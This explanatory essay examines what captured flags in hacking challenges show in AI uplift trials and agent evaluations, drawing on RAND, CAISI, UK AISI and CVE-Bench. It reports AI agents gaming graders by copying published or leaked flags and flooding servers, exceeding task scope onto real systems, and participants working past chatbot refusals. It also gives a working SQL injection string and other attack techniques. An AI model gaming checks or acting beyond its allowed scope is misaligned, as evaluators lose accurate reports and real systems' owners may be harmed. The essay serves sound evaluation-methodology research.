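# What a captured flag fails to show in hacking experiments

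## Flags, hacking challenges and trials of AI assistance

A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a deliberately vulnerable computer system or puzzle. Whoever solves it obtains a secret string of text, the flag. The first widely recognised CTF contest took place in 1996 at DEF CON, a hacker convention, and two formats now dominate. In a "jeopardy" contest, teams earn points for each flag they find in separate challenges covering cryptography, web security, digital forensics and similar fields. In an attack-defence contest, every team runs the same set of flawed services and steals flags from the others while keeping its own services working. Universities and employers also use CTFs for teaching and recruitment, respectively.

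Governments and AI companies want to know how much an AI model helps a person who is trying to break into computers. A common way to test this, adopted recently, is to give people hacking challenges, let some of them use AI, and count the flags they capture. Developers also count flags when they test an AI model working alone. What researchers can conclude from any of these experiments depends on what a flag stands for.

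### One challenge, from first look to flag

In a made-up web challenge of the easiest kind, the contest page shows a title, *Corner Bakery*, a value of 100 points, a web address and a one-line story saying that the manager keeps a private note in the staff area. The participant opens the address and finds a menu, opening hours and a staff login form. The participant tries an invented name and password and gets a "wrong password" message, then tries a name with a stray apostrophe at the end and gets a database error.

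That error gives the flaw away. The site builds its database query by pasting the visitor's input straight into a line of code, roughly like this:

`SELECT * FROM staff WHERE name = 'NAME' AND password = 'PASSWORD'`

The stray apostrophe ended the name too early and made the rest of the line invalid. So the participant enters `manager' -- ` as the name and anything as the password. The apostrophe now ends the name in the right place, and the two dashes turn the rest of the line, including the password check, into a comment that the database skips. The site logs the participant in as the manager, and the staff page displays a note that reads `flag{yesterdays_bread_half_price}`.

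This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the query. It is a textbook way to get past a login, and published challenges use the same kinds of weaknesses. SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges* covers a test of AI agents working alone on ten challenges, which the security firms Irregular and Wiz modelled on real incidents. The flaws in the challenges included authentication bypass, exposed secrets, and pages that store a visitor's malicious code and run it in other people's browsers.

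The participant submits the string on the contest page, and the scoring server compares it with the correct string, which the challenge author entered when building the exercise. If they match, the server credits the account and records the time. Otherwise it returns "incorrect" and, in most contests, allows another try. The server receives only an account, a challenge number, a string and a time. The apostrophe, the error page and the doctored login all passed between the participant and the bakery site, which is a separate program, so nobody can reconstruct those steps later unless the experimenters also record what participants type.

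The solution path is the series of steps someone took to get a flag. The intended solution is the path the author designed the challenge to require, which here means noticing that the login form passes raw input to the database and then exploiting that. The server checks only whether the submitted flag is correct, not how someone got it or whether they used the intended solution.

### Why experimenters count flags

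Grading by string comparison takes almost no effort. Without flags, experts would have to read each participant's account of an attack and judge whether it would have worked, which takes hours, and they can disagree. With flags, the challenge writer decides once what counts as success, and a program applies that decision identically to every submission. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes a simple version of this test for an AI model working alone. Amazon took forty publicly released CTF challenges, gave its model the program file, network recording or web address that each one required, asked for the flag, and reported the fraction solved in a single response.

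A flag is also the same target for everyone who attempts the challenge, so results are easy to compare, and organisers can even rank people and programs on one scoreboard. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* describes an April 2025 competition on Hack The Box, a commercial platform for hacking exercises, in which five of eight AI-agent teams solved 19 of 20 challenges. The best AI team finished just outside the top 20 in a field with 403 human teams.

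Experimenters can also control the surroundings by building a server for participants to attack. Breaking into it is legal and harms nobody, and the experimenters decide what every participant finds there. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, has studied hackers' psychology this way. In one of its experiments, each challenge opened with a cover story and a login credential, and the participant then worked through a multi-step attack on a small network. In another IARPA design, participants do similar time-limited challenges in a control version and a treatment version. Two groups do the versions in different orders, so that the effect of practice on the first version is not mistaken for an effect of the second.

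### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is the difference that access to AI makes to what people achieve. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running studies of uplift in biology, cybersecurity, medicine, software engineering and other fields. Of the 16 studies discussed, 15 were randomised trials with at least two arms, one with access to a language model and one without. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Paskov and colleagues concede that "uplift" is a misnomer, because some of these studies find no gain.

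Random assignment solves a problem that no amount of careful observation can. Nobody can watch the same person attempt the same challenge for the first time both with AI and without it. Write Y for the outcome, 1 if the participant submits the flag and 0 otherwise. Each participant then has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with AI and Y(0) without, and the experiment reveals only one of them. The researchers want the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over everybody. If chance alone decides who gets AI, then skill, patience and prior experience spread over the two arms alike, apart from luck, and the control arm's completion rate can stand in for what the AI arm would have managed unaided. The estimate is a subtraction:

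uplift = (solvers in AI arm ÷ people in AI arm) − (solvers in control arm ÷ people in control arm)

If 45 of 100 people solve a challenge with AI and 30 of 100 solve it without, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Each group's denominator should include everyone assigned to it, even people who gave up after an hour or barely used the AI, because dropping them would bring back the self-selection that random assignment removed.

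Without that random draw, a competition cannot isolate the effect of AI. NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event on Hack The Box, put 36 challenges to human-only teams and to teams of AI agents under human oversight. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that about 73 per cent of the AI teams finished at least one challenge, against 46 per cent of the human-only teams. These percentages leave out teams that registered but never attempted a challenge, 379 of 1,337 on the human side and 36 of 156 on the AI side. Some of the 27-point gap may well come from AI, but the competition cannot show how much, because the teams had entered as one kind or the other, and a team able to connect an AI agent to a hacking platform probably differs from the average entrant in other ways too. The ratio of AI to human solve rates fell from 3.2 across all participants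 to 1.69 among the top 5 per cent, which suggests that the mix of entrants matters.

### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, commissioned a randomised trial of hacking from RAND, an American nonprofit research institution. RAND published it on 28 May 2026 as *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) wanted to learn what AI does for would-be attackers below expert level, a group they thought earlier work had largely overlooked.

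The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. Half had AI tools, and the other half worked in control groups without them. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all used as chatbots. Participants had eight hours to work, according to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in which RAND gave the same challenges to AI agents. RAND sorted participants into tiers by skill and compared novices with technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

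The tasks covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND arranged them as three attack chains of differing difficulty. Each chain follows an intrusion from its beginning to its goal, and each step makes the next one possible. RAND split the chains into successive questions, so a participant who answered the first few and then got stuck still left a record of partial progress.

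Novices with AI completed the easiest chain 18 percentage points more often than novices without it. Among technical participants, the difference was 5 points. Nearly everybody failed the harder chains, with or without AI. RAND describes its uplift estimates for completed chains as generally statistically insignificant across the tiers.

By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if a gap at least that large would occur less than 5 per cent of the time when AI had no effect. Consider a hypothetical trial of 80 novices, with 40 in each arm, so that a 5-point difference is two people. If 12 finish without AI and 19 finish with it, the gap is 17.5 points, about the size RAND found. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with such data, runs from roughly −3.5 to +38.5 points. That range includes both zero and an effect twice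 as large as the one observed. Even if the true uplift were 17.5 points, a trial of this size would reach significance only a little more than a third of the time.

So the trial's results are compatible with AI giving novices no help with an easy chain, or a great deal of help. The difference between the tiers is even less certain, because it comes from subtracting one noisy estimate from another. RAND suggests that the larger figure for novices may reflect the "skill-levelling" found in other studies, in which AI helps the weakest performers most, but calls the evidence limited.

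On the harder chains, when almost nobody in either arm reaches the end, the difference in completion rates is near zero however much the AI helped along the way. The intermediate questions are more informative, and on these RAND found that uplift for novices was strongest at the start of each chain. It calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue rather than a steady boost at every step. *Script Kiddie Uplift* also scored partial progress, in a study where 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Each task was divided into substeps that experts had checked for feasibility, and participants with AI-written code got nearly one step further on average.

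RAND also found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though again without statistical significance. Regardless of sample size, these ratios are less trustworthy than the completion rates because they compare only people who finished, and AI may affect who finishes. If AI helps some weak novices finish, they are counted in the AI arm while similar novices in the control arm are left out, so randomization no longer ensures a comparison between comparable groups.

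Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse to answer them, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-up attempts. These refusals do not invalidate the trial, but they mean it measured the effect of access to commercial chatbots with their safeguards switched on. An attacker with an unrestricted model might benefit more.

### From flags to hacking ability

Proper randomisation guarantees that a gap in completion rates comes from AI access or from chance, but it doesn't establish what completion means. Paskov and colleagues treat this as a problem of construct validity, which is how well what a study does and measures corresponds to what it intends to measure. They consider it logically prior to the question of cause and effect. A trial can estimate the effect of AI on capturing flags perfectly and still mislead anyone who takes that for an effect on hacking.

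One difficulty is that a challenge can contain only a small part of an attack. An interviewee who works on a cybersecurity study worried about whether the lab environments were realistic enough. UK AISI similarly notes, about tests of AI models working alone, that even expert-level CTFs test particular skills in isolation, whereas real attacks link dozens of steps across many machines.

Even if every challenge perfectly replicated a real company's network, a captured flag would not show how the participant got it. Somebody who copies the bakery's flag from a neighbour's screen submits the same characters as somebody who worked out the injection. Copying is a shortcut, a way to get the flag without the skill the task is meant to measure. Handing the work to the AI is different, because an uplift trial tests the skill of the person together with whatever tools the arm allows. If a chatbot spots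 the faulty login form and explains how to exploit it, that is the help the experimenters want to measure.

A flag count measures hacking ability only if participants must carry out the attack, with or without permitted help, to get the flag, or if the experimenters can tell who got it another way. A trial that reports only the difference between its arms could rely on a weaker condition, that shortcuts add the same number of percentage points to the completion rate in each arm.

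## What a correct flag proves

When a scoring server accepts a flag, people usually want to conclude that the participant could break into a real system of the same kind. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The string is correct.
2. The participant obtained it by working on the challenge.
3. The participant's path used the skill that the experiment sets out to measure.
4. The same ability would work on a real target.

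The scoring server establishes only the first premise, and its result is rarely wrong unless the challenge author entered the wrong string. Experimenters have to establish the others separately or assume them.

A correct flag doesn't prove that the solver used the skill the challenge was meant to test. If a bakery site is built to test SQL injection, someone can explore the site, find the flag in a forgotten setup file, and solve the challenge without using SQL injection.

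An attacker can solve a challenge flawlessly and still fail against a real target. Everyone who enters a CTF knows that a weakness exists and that a flag lies behind it. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, on the firm's test of AI agents working alone, describes flags as clear finish lines that keep an agent going after partial progress. Success against real companies comes by degrees and is harder to recognise. Most challenges also have no active defenders, so a captured flag doesn't show whether the attacker would have escaped notice. After AI agents had solved all of RAND's challenges, Sperisen and colleagues recommended testing against defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

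### Five classes of solve

Anyone who knows the solution path can sort a solve into one of five classes, shown here with the bakery challenge.

| Class | What the participant does | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Injects a command through the login form | None within the exercise; real targets may still differ |
| Valid by another path | Logs in with the manager's weak password, found by trying common ones | None, unless the experiment measures injection in particular |
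| Exercise flaw | Finds the flag in a setup file that the challenge builder forgot to delete | The ability would not work on a real target, and the path usually skips the measured skill too |
| Guessed | Notices that the contest's flags are all jokes about the story, and hits on the right one | The participant did not obtain the flag by working on the challenge |
| Copied or looked up | Gets the flag from a friend or a published solution | The participant did not obtain the flag by working on the challenge |

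Exercise flaws, guesses and copied flags are shortcuts. A valid solve by another path isn't, even though the challenge author never planned for it.

Most of these classes have turned up in tests of AI agents working alone. In late 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published findings from a search of its own test records. Some agents had fetched flags from solutions posted online. Others had found a solution string in a configuration file that CAISI had accidentally left within reach. Agents also often tried to guess flags from the wording of the challenge, but never succeeded.

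The harder a challenge is, the more a shortcut can weaken its flag as evidence of skill, because making the intended solution harder doesn't necessarily make the shortcut harder to find. Suppose 100 people attempt a challenge, 30 of them have the skill and solve it as intended, and one in ten of the other 70 finds a shortcut. The server records 37 flags, and 30 of them, or 81 per cent, come from people with the skill. Now suppose the challenge is harder, so that only 10 people have the skill, but the shortcut is as easy to find as before. Nine of the other 90 find it, and only 10 of the 19 flags, or 53 per cent, come from people with the skill. Solution paths therefore most need checking on the hardest challenges, where a flag would also worry a government most.

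### Two tests for a valid solve

Two tests help when a solve is hard to classify. The skill test is whether the path used the skill that the experiment measures. The realism test is whether the path would exist on a real target. An intended solve of a well-built challenge passes both and a copied flag fails both, but many other solves pass only one.

**A default password.** Suppose the person who built the bakery site installed a page for managing the database and forgot to change its default password. A participant tries `admin` as both name and password, gets in and reads the manager's note. This passes the realism test, because real businesses make the same mistake and attackers know to try default passwords. It passes the skill test if the experimenters want to know who can break into a small company's website by any means, but not if they want to know who can perform an injection.

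The builder's mistake doesn't matter, since a real administrator could have made the same one. It would matter if the password had opened the control panel the contest organisers use to start and stop the challenge servers. A real bakery has no such panel, so getting in that way would be an exercise flaw.

**A public exploit.** Suppose a challenge runs an old version of a well-known program, with a vulnerability that the program's maker fixed years ago, and the participant downloads and runs somebody else's exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the vulnerability. Real organisations often fail to install fixes, so this passes the realism test. Unskilled attackers, or "script kiddies", have also traditionally worked this way. Sperisen and colleagues note that such people used to be unable to exploit even known vulnerabilities without code from more skilled programmers. The solve is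 therefore valid in a study of low-skilled attackers, but not in a study of who can write exploits.

CAISI changed the rules for CVE-Bench, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must develop an exploit for a publicly known vulnerability. The old rules barred models from looking up any further information about the vulnerability. CAISI decided this was too broad, because human researchers often download a program's source code and study it, and a test that forbids legitimate strategies can understate what a model could do in practice. The new rules let models inspect the source code but not look up exploit code or detailed analyses of the vulnerability.

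A participant could find both a published exploit and a published solution to the challenge with a search engine, but the exploit is far more useful to an attacker. It works against any unpatched copy of the program, whereas the flag in the solution is useful only for that one exercise.

A participant guesses likely file names on the bakery's web server and finds `backup.zip`. If the file contains a copy of the staff database, including the manager's note, the path passes the realism test, because companies do leave such copies on web servers and attackers look for them. If it contains the challenge author's notes, including the flag, the participant has found an exercise flaw, because no real target would have such a file. An experimenter who knows only that the participant "found a backup file" can't tell which happened.

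When RAND gave its challenges to AI agents, one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left behind on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues suggest that agents could do the same to real systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in. That is a good argument that this kind of attack is realistic, but the flag still makes the later model look more capable than it is on its own, because another attacker had done part of the work.

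Suppose a participant pastes the bakery's error message into a chatbot and gets back the line `manager' -- ` with instructions to type it into the name box. The participant captures the flag without learning what a database query is. This is the intended attack, and it would work on a real website with the same flaw, but it is unclear whether the flag shows the participant's ability or the chatbot's.

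A misuse study tests the person and the AI together, so the solve counts in full. The AI has turned a failed break-in into a successful one, and a real bakery would lose its data whether or not the intruder understood SQL. Outside the laboratory, too, people with limited skills use AI in this kind of work. Anthropic reports banning a user with limited coding abilities who was using its Claude model to develop malware. Excluding solves that participants didn't understand would remove much of the effect the study is meant to measure.

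In an exam, a flag obtained by copying a line from a chatbot is a failure, just as it would be if the line came from a neighbour. A university or an employer wants to know what the person can do, including when the AI is unavailable or wrong, and the flag gives no evidence of that.

Understanding still matters somewhat in a misuse study, because it affects whether the ability carries over to a real target. If a real login form differs slightly and the chatbot's line fails, a person who understands the attack can adapt it, while others depend on the chatbot to do so. In RAND's trial, nearly everybody with a chatbot still got stuck on the harder chains. AI agents have since made a lack of understanding much less of an obstacle. With Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting its models run commands on a computer, Sperisen and colleagues solved each of the trial's challenges in under an hour,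 for less than 20 dollars in total. Their prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only to deal with processes that had hung. They infer from the simplicity of the prompts that anyone who can install the tool could now do the same, which is plausible.

### Two definitions of cheating

Government testers differ on what counts as cheating by an AI agent working alone. CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the agent broke no explicit rule, and regardless of whether the agent understood, or should have understood, that the solution was unwelcome.

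The UK institute's definition has more conditions. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action that is out of scope for the task or explicitly against its rules, which a model takes in order to reach its goal through a shortcut, workaround or unintended solution. UK AISI doesn't require an intention to deceive either. (By this definition, every model it tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time.)

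If the evaluator built the bakery to test injection, logging in with the default password `admin` is cheating by CAISI's definition because it violates the evaluator's intent. It isn't cheating by UK AISI's definition as long as the database page is part of the target and the rules don't forbid trying passwords.

The words "out of scope" cover actions that a list of prohibitions would miss. In one UK AISI test, a prompt told the models to compromise three networks and retrieve a final flag. The models went further, and at one point seemed to recognise that they were dealing with the real GitHub, the public site where programmers share code. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, said this was beyond the scope of the assignment but "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions", according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s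 Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Under UK AISI's definition, going out of scope is enough, even without breaking an explicit prohibition.

CAISI's definition is more useful for deciding what a flag proves, because a flag obtained through a loophole is equally misleading whether or not a rule forbade the loophole. This matters even more with human participants, who may stumble on a flag in a setup file without doing anything wrong. "Cheating" is the wrong word for that, but experimenters still shouldn't count the solve as evidence of hacking ability. UK AISI's definition is better for judging conduct, since it is unfair to blame people for violating an intention nobody told them about.

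Relying on the evaluator's intent is risky because evaluators can change their minds about it after seeing the results. An experimenter who expected AI to help a lot might, without meaning to, look harder for reasons to disqualify solves in the control arm. So evaluators need to write down what they intend before anybody starts. CAISI now recommends that task prompts include all the rules that the evaluators plan to enforce, and no others. It found that models working on CVE-Bench had been knocking out target servers without using the named vulnerability, for instance by flooding a server with random data, so it added a rule to the prompt that such an attempt counts as a failure.

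### How well flags track skill

If shortcuts are rare and the challenges are good, people who capture more flags should also do better on other measures of hacking skill. *An Offline Capture The Flag-Style Virtual Machine* (Chothia and Novakovic, 2015) tested this on security courses at the University of Birmingham. Each student ran their own copy of a virtual machine, a simulated computer containing vulnerable programs, which generated flags unique to that copy. Students had to submit the flags with written explanations of how they had got them. Markers graded the written work out of 100, with about a third of the marks for a basic solution, a third for an optimal one and a third for a clear understanding of the problem.

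Over three runs of the course, the number of flags students captured correlated closely with their written marks, at 0.92, 0.84 and 0.93, where 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Among students with marks of 70 or more, the top grade, the correlations were only 0.37, 0.22 and 0.68. Every student who had captured the flag for a question had also written a good answer to it. Outstanding answers differed from good ones in depth, such as proposing an adequate fix for a flawed protocol. In an exercise on working out what a compiled program does, the stronger students could explain the program completely, while weaker ones had found its vulnerabilities by trial and error and still got the flag.

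Chothia and Novakovic conclude that flags are an excellent indicator of basic knowledge and technical ability, but not of deeper understanding. Both claims need some discounting. The written mark partly rewarded the same working attack that produced the flag, and the markers used the flags to check the written answers, so a high overall correlation between flags and written marks was to be expected. If most of the top students had nearly all the flags, their flag counts varied little, which would have lowered the correlation in that group anyway.

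The written answers also helped to keep the flags honest. Some students said there was no point in copying a flag when they would have to explain it. Even so, the unique flags exposed three groups of students whose flags carried identical or inconsistent machine identifiers:

- Four students had copied from each other, and admitted it.
- Two students turned out to be sharing one virtual machine for innocent reasons, because their tablets were too weak to run it properly.
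- One student had posted a screenshot of his flag on Facebook to show off, and a "friend" typed it in and submitted it before he did.

In a fourth case, two students had obtained their own flags but plagiarised the written answers. Checking only the flags would have missed the plagiarism.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang, 2020), a later study, found a weaker relationship. It collected data from 37 of the 120 students on a course in Singapore that used two CTFs as homework. The correlation between CTF scores and marks on the rest of the course was 0.31, or 0.50 with optional bonus challenges included. Students had almost a month for each assignment and could take hints for free. At least half of them got full marks on the compulsory challenges, so counting those flags can't distinguish between these students. Three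 students also admitted to using flags that their classmates had shared.

In this course, incorrect flags were about as informative as correct ones. Students who submitted more incorrect flags tended to get lower midterm marks, with a correlation of −0.47. The study was a harder test of flags than the Birmingham study because it compared them with exams and quizzes, not with written work on the same exercises.

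These students worked before chatbots could write exploits. CyLab, the security institute at Carnegie Mellon University that runs the picoCTF competition, has compared its contest results from 2021 to 2026. Between 2021 and 2025, the teams ranked 6th to 50th solved between 71 and 92 per cent of the hard challenges each year. In 2026, CyLab Academy reports, every team in that range solved all of them. The top 50 teams all finished with the same score, so only their speed separated them.

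Teams also solved the hard challenges much faster. CyLab recorded how long the first team took to solve each one, and the median was 5 minutes in 2026, compared with 40 to 340 minutes in the previous five years. These times reflect only the fastest of nearly 3,000 teams, but ordinary teams improved too. The share of all teams solving a hard challenge rose from between 5 and 7 per cent to more than 18 per cent.

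Among returning players whose second contest came before AI tools were widely available, 84 per cent improved their percentile rank in the field, compared with 41 per cent of those whose second contest came after 2023. CyLab suggests that some returning players may have used AI to raise their scores without developing the skill that the scores are supposed to represent.

The comparison is weak evidence, as CyLab partly acknowledges. The earlier group has 800 people and the later one 3,824, and the later group probably includes more casual players. A player can also improve and still fall in percentile if the field improves faster. The only baseline from before AI is people who played in both 2021 and 2022, and 2022 was unusual because picoCTF had expanded its beginner track.

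The broader case that AI changed the contest is stronger, though indirect. CyLab considered three other explanations:

- **Easier challenges.** CyLab says that it kept the difficulty stable.
- **Leaked flags.** In the past, leaks had shown up as delayed bursts of solves by lower-ranked teams, but in 2026 the fast solves came as soon as the contest opened. This rules out leaks during the contest better than it rules out a leak beforehand.
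- **More talented entrants.** CyLab argues that talent would have raised everybody's results, whereas returning players' rankings improved less often than before. This leans on the weak comparison above.

CyLab calls AI the most plausible main cause, but it can't observe whether anyone used AI on a particular solve. It also says it can't reliably tell from its data who understands a solution and who can merely obtain one.

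A CTF is a less reliable exam when students can get a working attack from AI. This isn't in itself a problem for a misuse study, which counts working attacks obtained with AI. But misuse studies can't simply apply the Birmingham finding that capturing flags goes with basic competence, because the Birmingham students had to work out the attacks themselves.

### When the flag is missing

A missing flag doesn't prove that the participant lacks the skill, either. On the bakery site, one participant might notice the database error, work out how the login query is built and run out of time while fixing a misplaced quotation mark. Another might never get past the menu. The server would record no flag for either of them.

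In the Birmingham marks, Chothia and Novakovic found that students with fewer flags sometimes scored better overall, because some of the best answers on the compiled-program exercise came from students who hadn't submitted flags for all of its other questions. Aguirre and colleagues reduced this error in RAND's trial by splitting their attack chains into questions that recorded partial progress.

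Sometimes a flag is impossible to capture. During one of its tests of an AI model, UK AISI accidentally misconfigured a challenge so that it couldn't be solved. A zero on that task doesn't measure the model's ability. Rules can have a similar effect if they forbid a method that a real attacker would use, because someone who could have broken in that way will either fail or have the solve disqualified.

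False solves and missing flags can also cancel out in the total. If ten people capture the flag through a shortcut while ten others do nearly all of the work and fall just short, the number of flags looks right, but the server has credited the wrong ten people. In a misuse study, the ten who fell short may be the more worrying group, because a trial ends after a few hours, while a real attacker who is one step from finishing can come back the next day.

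## Solution paths the challenge author did not intend

An author can show that a challenge has a solution by solving it once, but showing that it has no easier solution would mean ruling out everything a participant might try. *CVE-Bench* (2025) describes a set of exploit-writing tasks for AI agents, based on 40 real web application vulnerabilities rated critical in severity. The developers reproduced a working exploit for each vulnerability, but some tasks still had second solutions, which the developers noticed only when agents started using them.

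Most documented cases of unintended solutions come from tests of AI agents working alone and from contest organisers who wrote up their own mistakes. Human trials use the same kinds of challenge, so they can have the same problem.

### An easier weakness beside the intended one

Challenge authors plant a weakness in a program, but the program usually depends on a lot of software that they didn't write. *DiceCTF 2023 Writeups* (2023), by one of the competition's challenge authors, describes a web challenge called *unfinished*, which went out less than 12 hours before the competition started. The site checks whether other websites are up by running a standard download program, and a gap in the login check lets anyone use this feature. The intended solution was to make the download program save a settings file, then run it again with those settings so that it sent a hand-built message to the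 database holding the flag.

A few teams got in another way. On startup, the software behind the site looks for certain optional files, including in a folder that participants could write to. These teams saved their own code there and crashed the site, which ran the code when it restarted. Nobody had tested the challenge beforehand. Fourteen teams solved it in all.

The unplanned route took skill, and a careless company could leave the same folder open, so these solves are valid. They would be shortcuts only in an experiment on database attacks. The same author's hardest web challenge was to escape from a restricted programming environment. Three teams managed it, and two of them used a method that the author hadn't planned but that was not easy either.

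At SDCTF, a 2024 competition, a challenge author who writes as Sean hid a flag in the code of a web page, which every visitor's browser downloads. He split the flag into functions that each return a single letter, and he attached a decoy copy of the code so that the browser's inspection tools would display a harmless version. But he forgot to disguise the messages printed beside the flag check, so participants could search the code for the word "flag", copy a few lines and run them. The challenge got 106 solves, and Sean concluded that the decoy had played a very minor part. He had meant the challenge to be easy, so the oversight did little harm to the contest. But an experimenter who used the challenge to test whether people can see through misleading code would mostly have tested whether they can search text.

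Sometimes the easier way to solve a challenge is to make a large number of guesses. rCTF, a platform for running competitions, warns challenge authors about secrets of 24 bits or fewer, because a program can try all of the possibilities, which number about 17 million at most. It also warns against programs that compare a submitted flag with the real one character by character and stop at the first mistake. Such a program runs very slightly longer for each correct character, so a participant can time it and work out the flag one character at a time. If a flag has 20 unknown characters, each one of 95 printable symbols, the number of possible combinations is 40 digits long, but with the timing leak a participant needs at most 1,900 guesses. Real software sometimes leaks secrets this way too, so the path passes the realism test, but it fails the skill test if the task was to understand how the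 program works.

Three CVE-Bench tasks used the same version of LoLLMS, a program for running language models, and that version contained the vulnerabilities for all three tasks. An agent asked to exploit one vulnerability could reach its goal through another. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that in a separate task, an attacker could open the administrator's page without logging in.

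*2025 idekctf CTFinder Writeup*, an organiser's account, describes the most extreme case, a challenge built around a chatbot service. More teams solved it than its author had expected, and when the author last checked the solvers' methods, no team had used the intended one. The author had suspected certain weak spots but left them open, thinking that patching them all would make the challenge messy and that any unintended route would be hard anyway. The unintended routes may well have been hard, but the solve count doesn't measure how many teams could do what the challenge set out to test.

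### A grader that checks only the result

Instead of flags, CVE-Bench uses a program that watches the target server for a particular effect, such as a new file or a crash, and records success when the effect appears. Like a flag comparison, this check shows that something happened but not how.

CAISI searched its records of 15 such tasks and found that five models (Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o) had produced the right effect without exploiting the named vulnerability. GPT-4o sent the flood of random data that CAISI later ruled out. The task called for a specially formatted request that would send the server into an endless loop, but the grader did not distinguish between the two. Attackers do flood real servers, but a flood is no evidence that the model can exploit the vulnerability. According to CAISI, several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks. This makes the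 problem hard to spot from scores alone, because a task that many models solve looks easy.

Zhu and colleagues found two more checks of this kind. In one type of attack, the attacker tricks a web application into contacting a server that outsiders shouldn't be able to reach. The grader checked whether that server had received a visit. But the agent was on the same virtual network as the server, so it could visit the server directly without attacking the web application.

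The other check was for a form of SQL injection that works by timing. An attacker who can't see the database's answers adds an instruction to pause, roughly "if the first letter of the password is A, wait five seconds", and learns the answer from the delay. The grader looked for a pause instruction in the database's log. But the database doesn't evaluate Y in "X and Y" if X is false, so an agent could put the pause where it would never run, learn nothing, and still pass. Two other tasks counted a failed login as successful.

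When Zhu and colleagues repaired the visiting check, which affected three tasks, agents' success rates fell by up to 10 per cent. Rates fell by up to 32.5 per cent when they repaired the timing check, which affected nine. These figures can't be percentage points across all 40 tasks, because losing every solve on nine tasks would lower the total by only 22.5 points. They are probably relative declines, or rates for a subset of tasks. Shortcuts may not account for the whole decline. The repaired timing check required agents to extract data from a particular column of the database, which is harder than making the database pause, so some agents that had performed a genuine injection probably failed it too.

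A flag challenge has the same weakness if a program displays the flag whenever some condition is met. The bakery site from the earlier example displays its note to anyone it has recorded as the manager. If it keeps that record in a cookie, a small file in the visitor's browser, a participant can edit the cookie, skip the login form, and get the correct flag without performing an injection.

### An answer left in the environment

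A flag has to exist on both the target and the scoring system, and more copies tend to end up in setup files and notes. The solution string that agents found in CAISI's configuration file was one of these copies. It came from Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past human competitions. CAISI calls this "solution contamination", meaning that an agent uses information that the evaluator did not intend it to have and that a realistic setting would not offer. The term also covers agents that fetch published solutions from the internet.

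A simple example from human players is *Idoriot*, a web challenge in ImaginaryCTF 2023. Its registration form contained a hidden field with a random user number, and the site treated user number 0 as the administrator. *Imaginary2023 Writeup*, a player's account, shows the intended solution, which is to change the number to 0, submit the form and read the flag on the next page. The site's code loaded that flag from a file called `flag.txt`. *ICTF 2023*, another player's account, gives the solution as going directly to that file's address.

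Both players would have submitted the same flag. Its text happens to describe the intended method, which exploits an insecure reference in a hidden form field, so even a player who had never looked at the form would have submitted a flag describing its weakness.

Leftover answers can be less obvious than a text file. SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI agents fix bugs in real software, gives the agent a copy of the project from before the fix. Some copies also included the project's later history. CAISI saw Claude Opus 4 reading some of these later changes, though not the fix for the bug it was working on.

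The hosting can also expose flags. On a rented cloud server, a challenge program can often reach an internal service that issues the server's credentials, and rCTF's guidance recommends blocking that access. A participant who obtained those credentials might be able to reach the other challenges on the same system and their flags. The guidance also recommends treating every challenge as if participants already control it, even when the intended solution doesn't give them control.

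In 2026, agents under test sometimes went outside the exercise to look for a flag. Anthropic reported that a misunderstanding had left a supposedly closed test environment connected to the internet, and that its models had treated real systems there as part of the target.

### A target somebody has already broken into

RAND ran into unintended solution paths when it re-tested the challenges from the human trial by Aguirre and colleagues. In the re-test, published on 25 June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, and one model continued a break-in that another model had started.

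The finding that agents can solve the whole set still holds, because the earlier progress was also made by an agent. But the time and cost of the later run understate what an attack from scratch would take, and they can't be used to compare the two models.

Sperisen and colleagues also suggest that tests like these are approaching saturation, where agents solve everything and the scores no longer separate them. They note that AI may be helping defenders too, which tests against undefended machines don't measure.

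Leftover state is a bigger danger in a human trial that reuses machines, because there it can change the estimate of uplift. An attacker may leave behind a new administrator account, a changed password, an uploaded tool or a list of the commands that worked, so the next person to use the machine may find part of the attack already done.

The direction of the error depends on how the experimenters allocate the machines. Suppose 30 per cent of people with AI can solve a challenge on a clean machine and 15 per cent of people without it can, so the true uplift is 15 percentage points. Suppose also that five people use each machine in turn, and that once one of them succeeds, everyone who uses that machine afterwards does too. This second assumption is extreme, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

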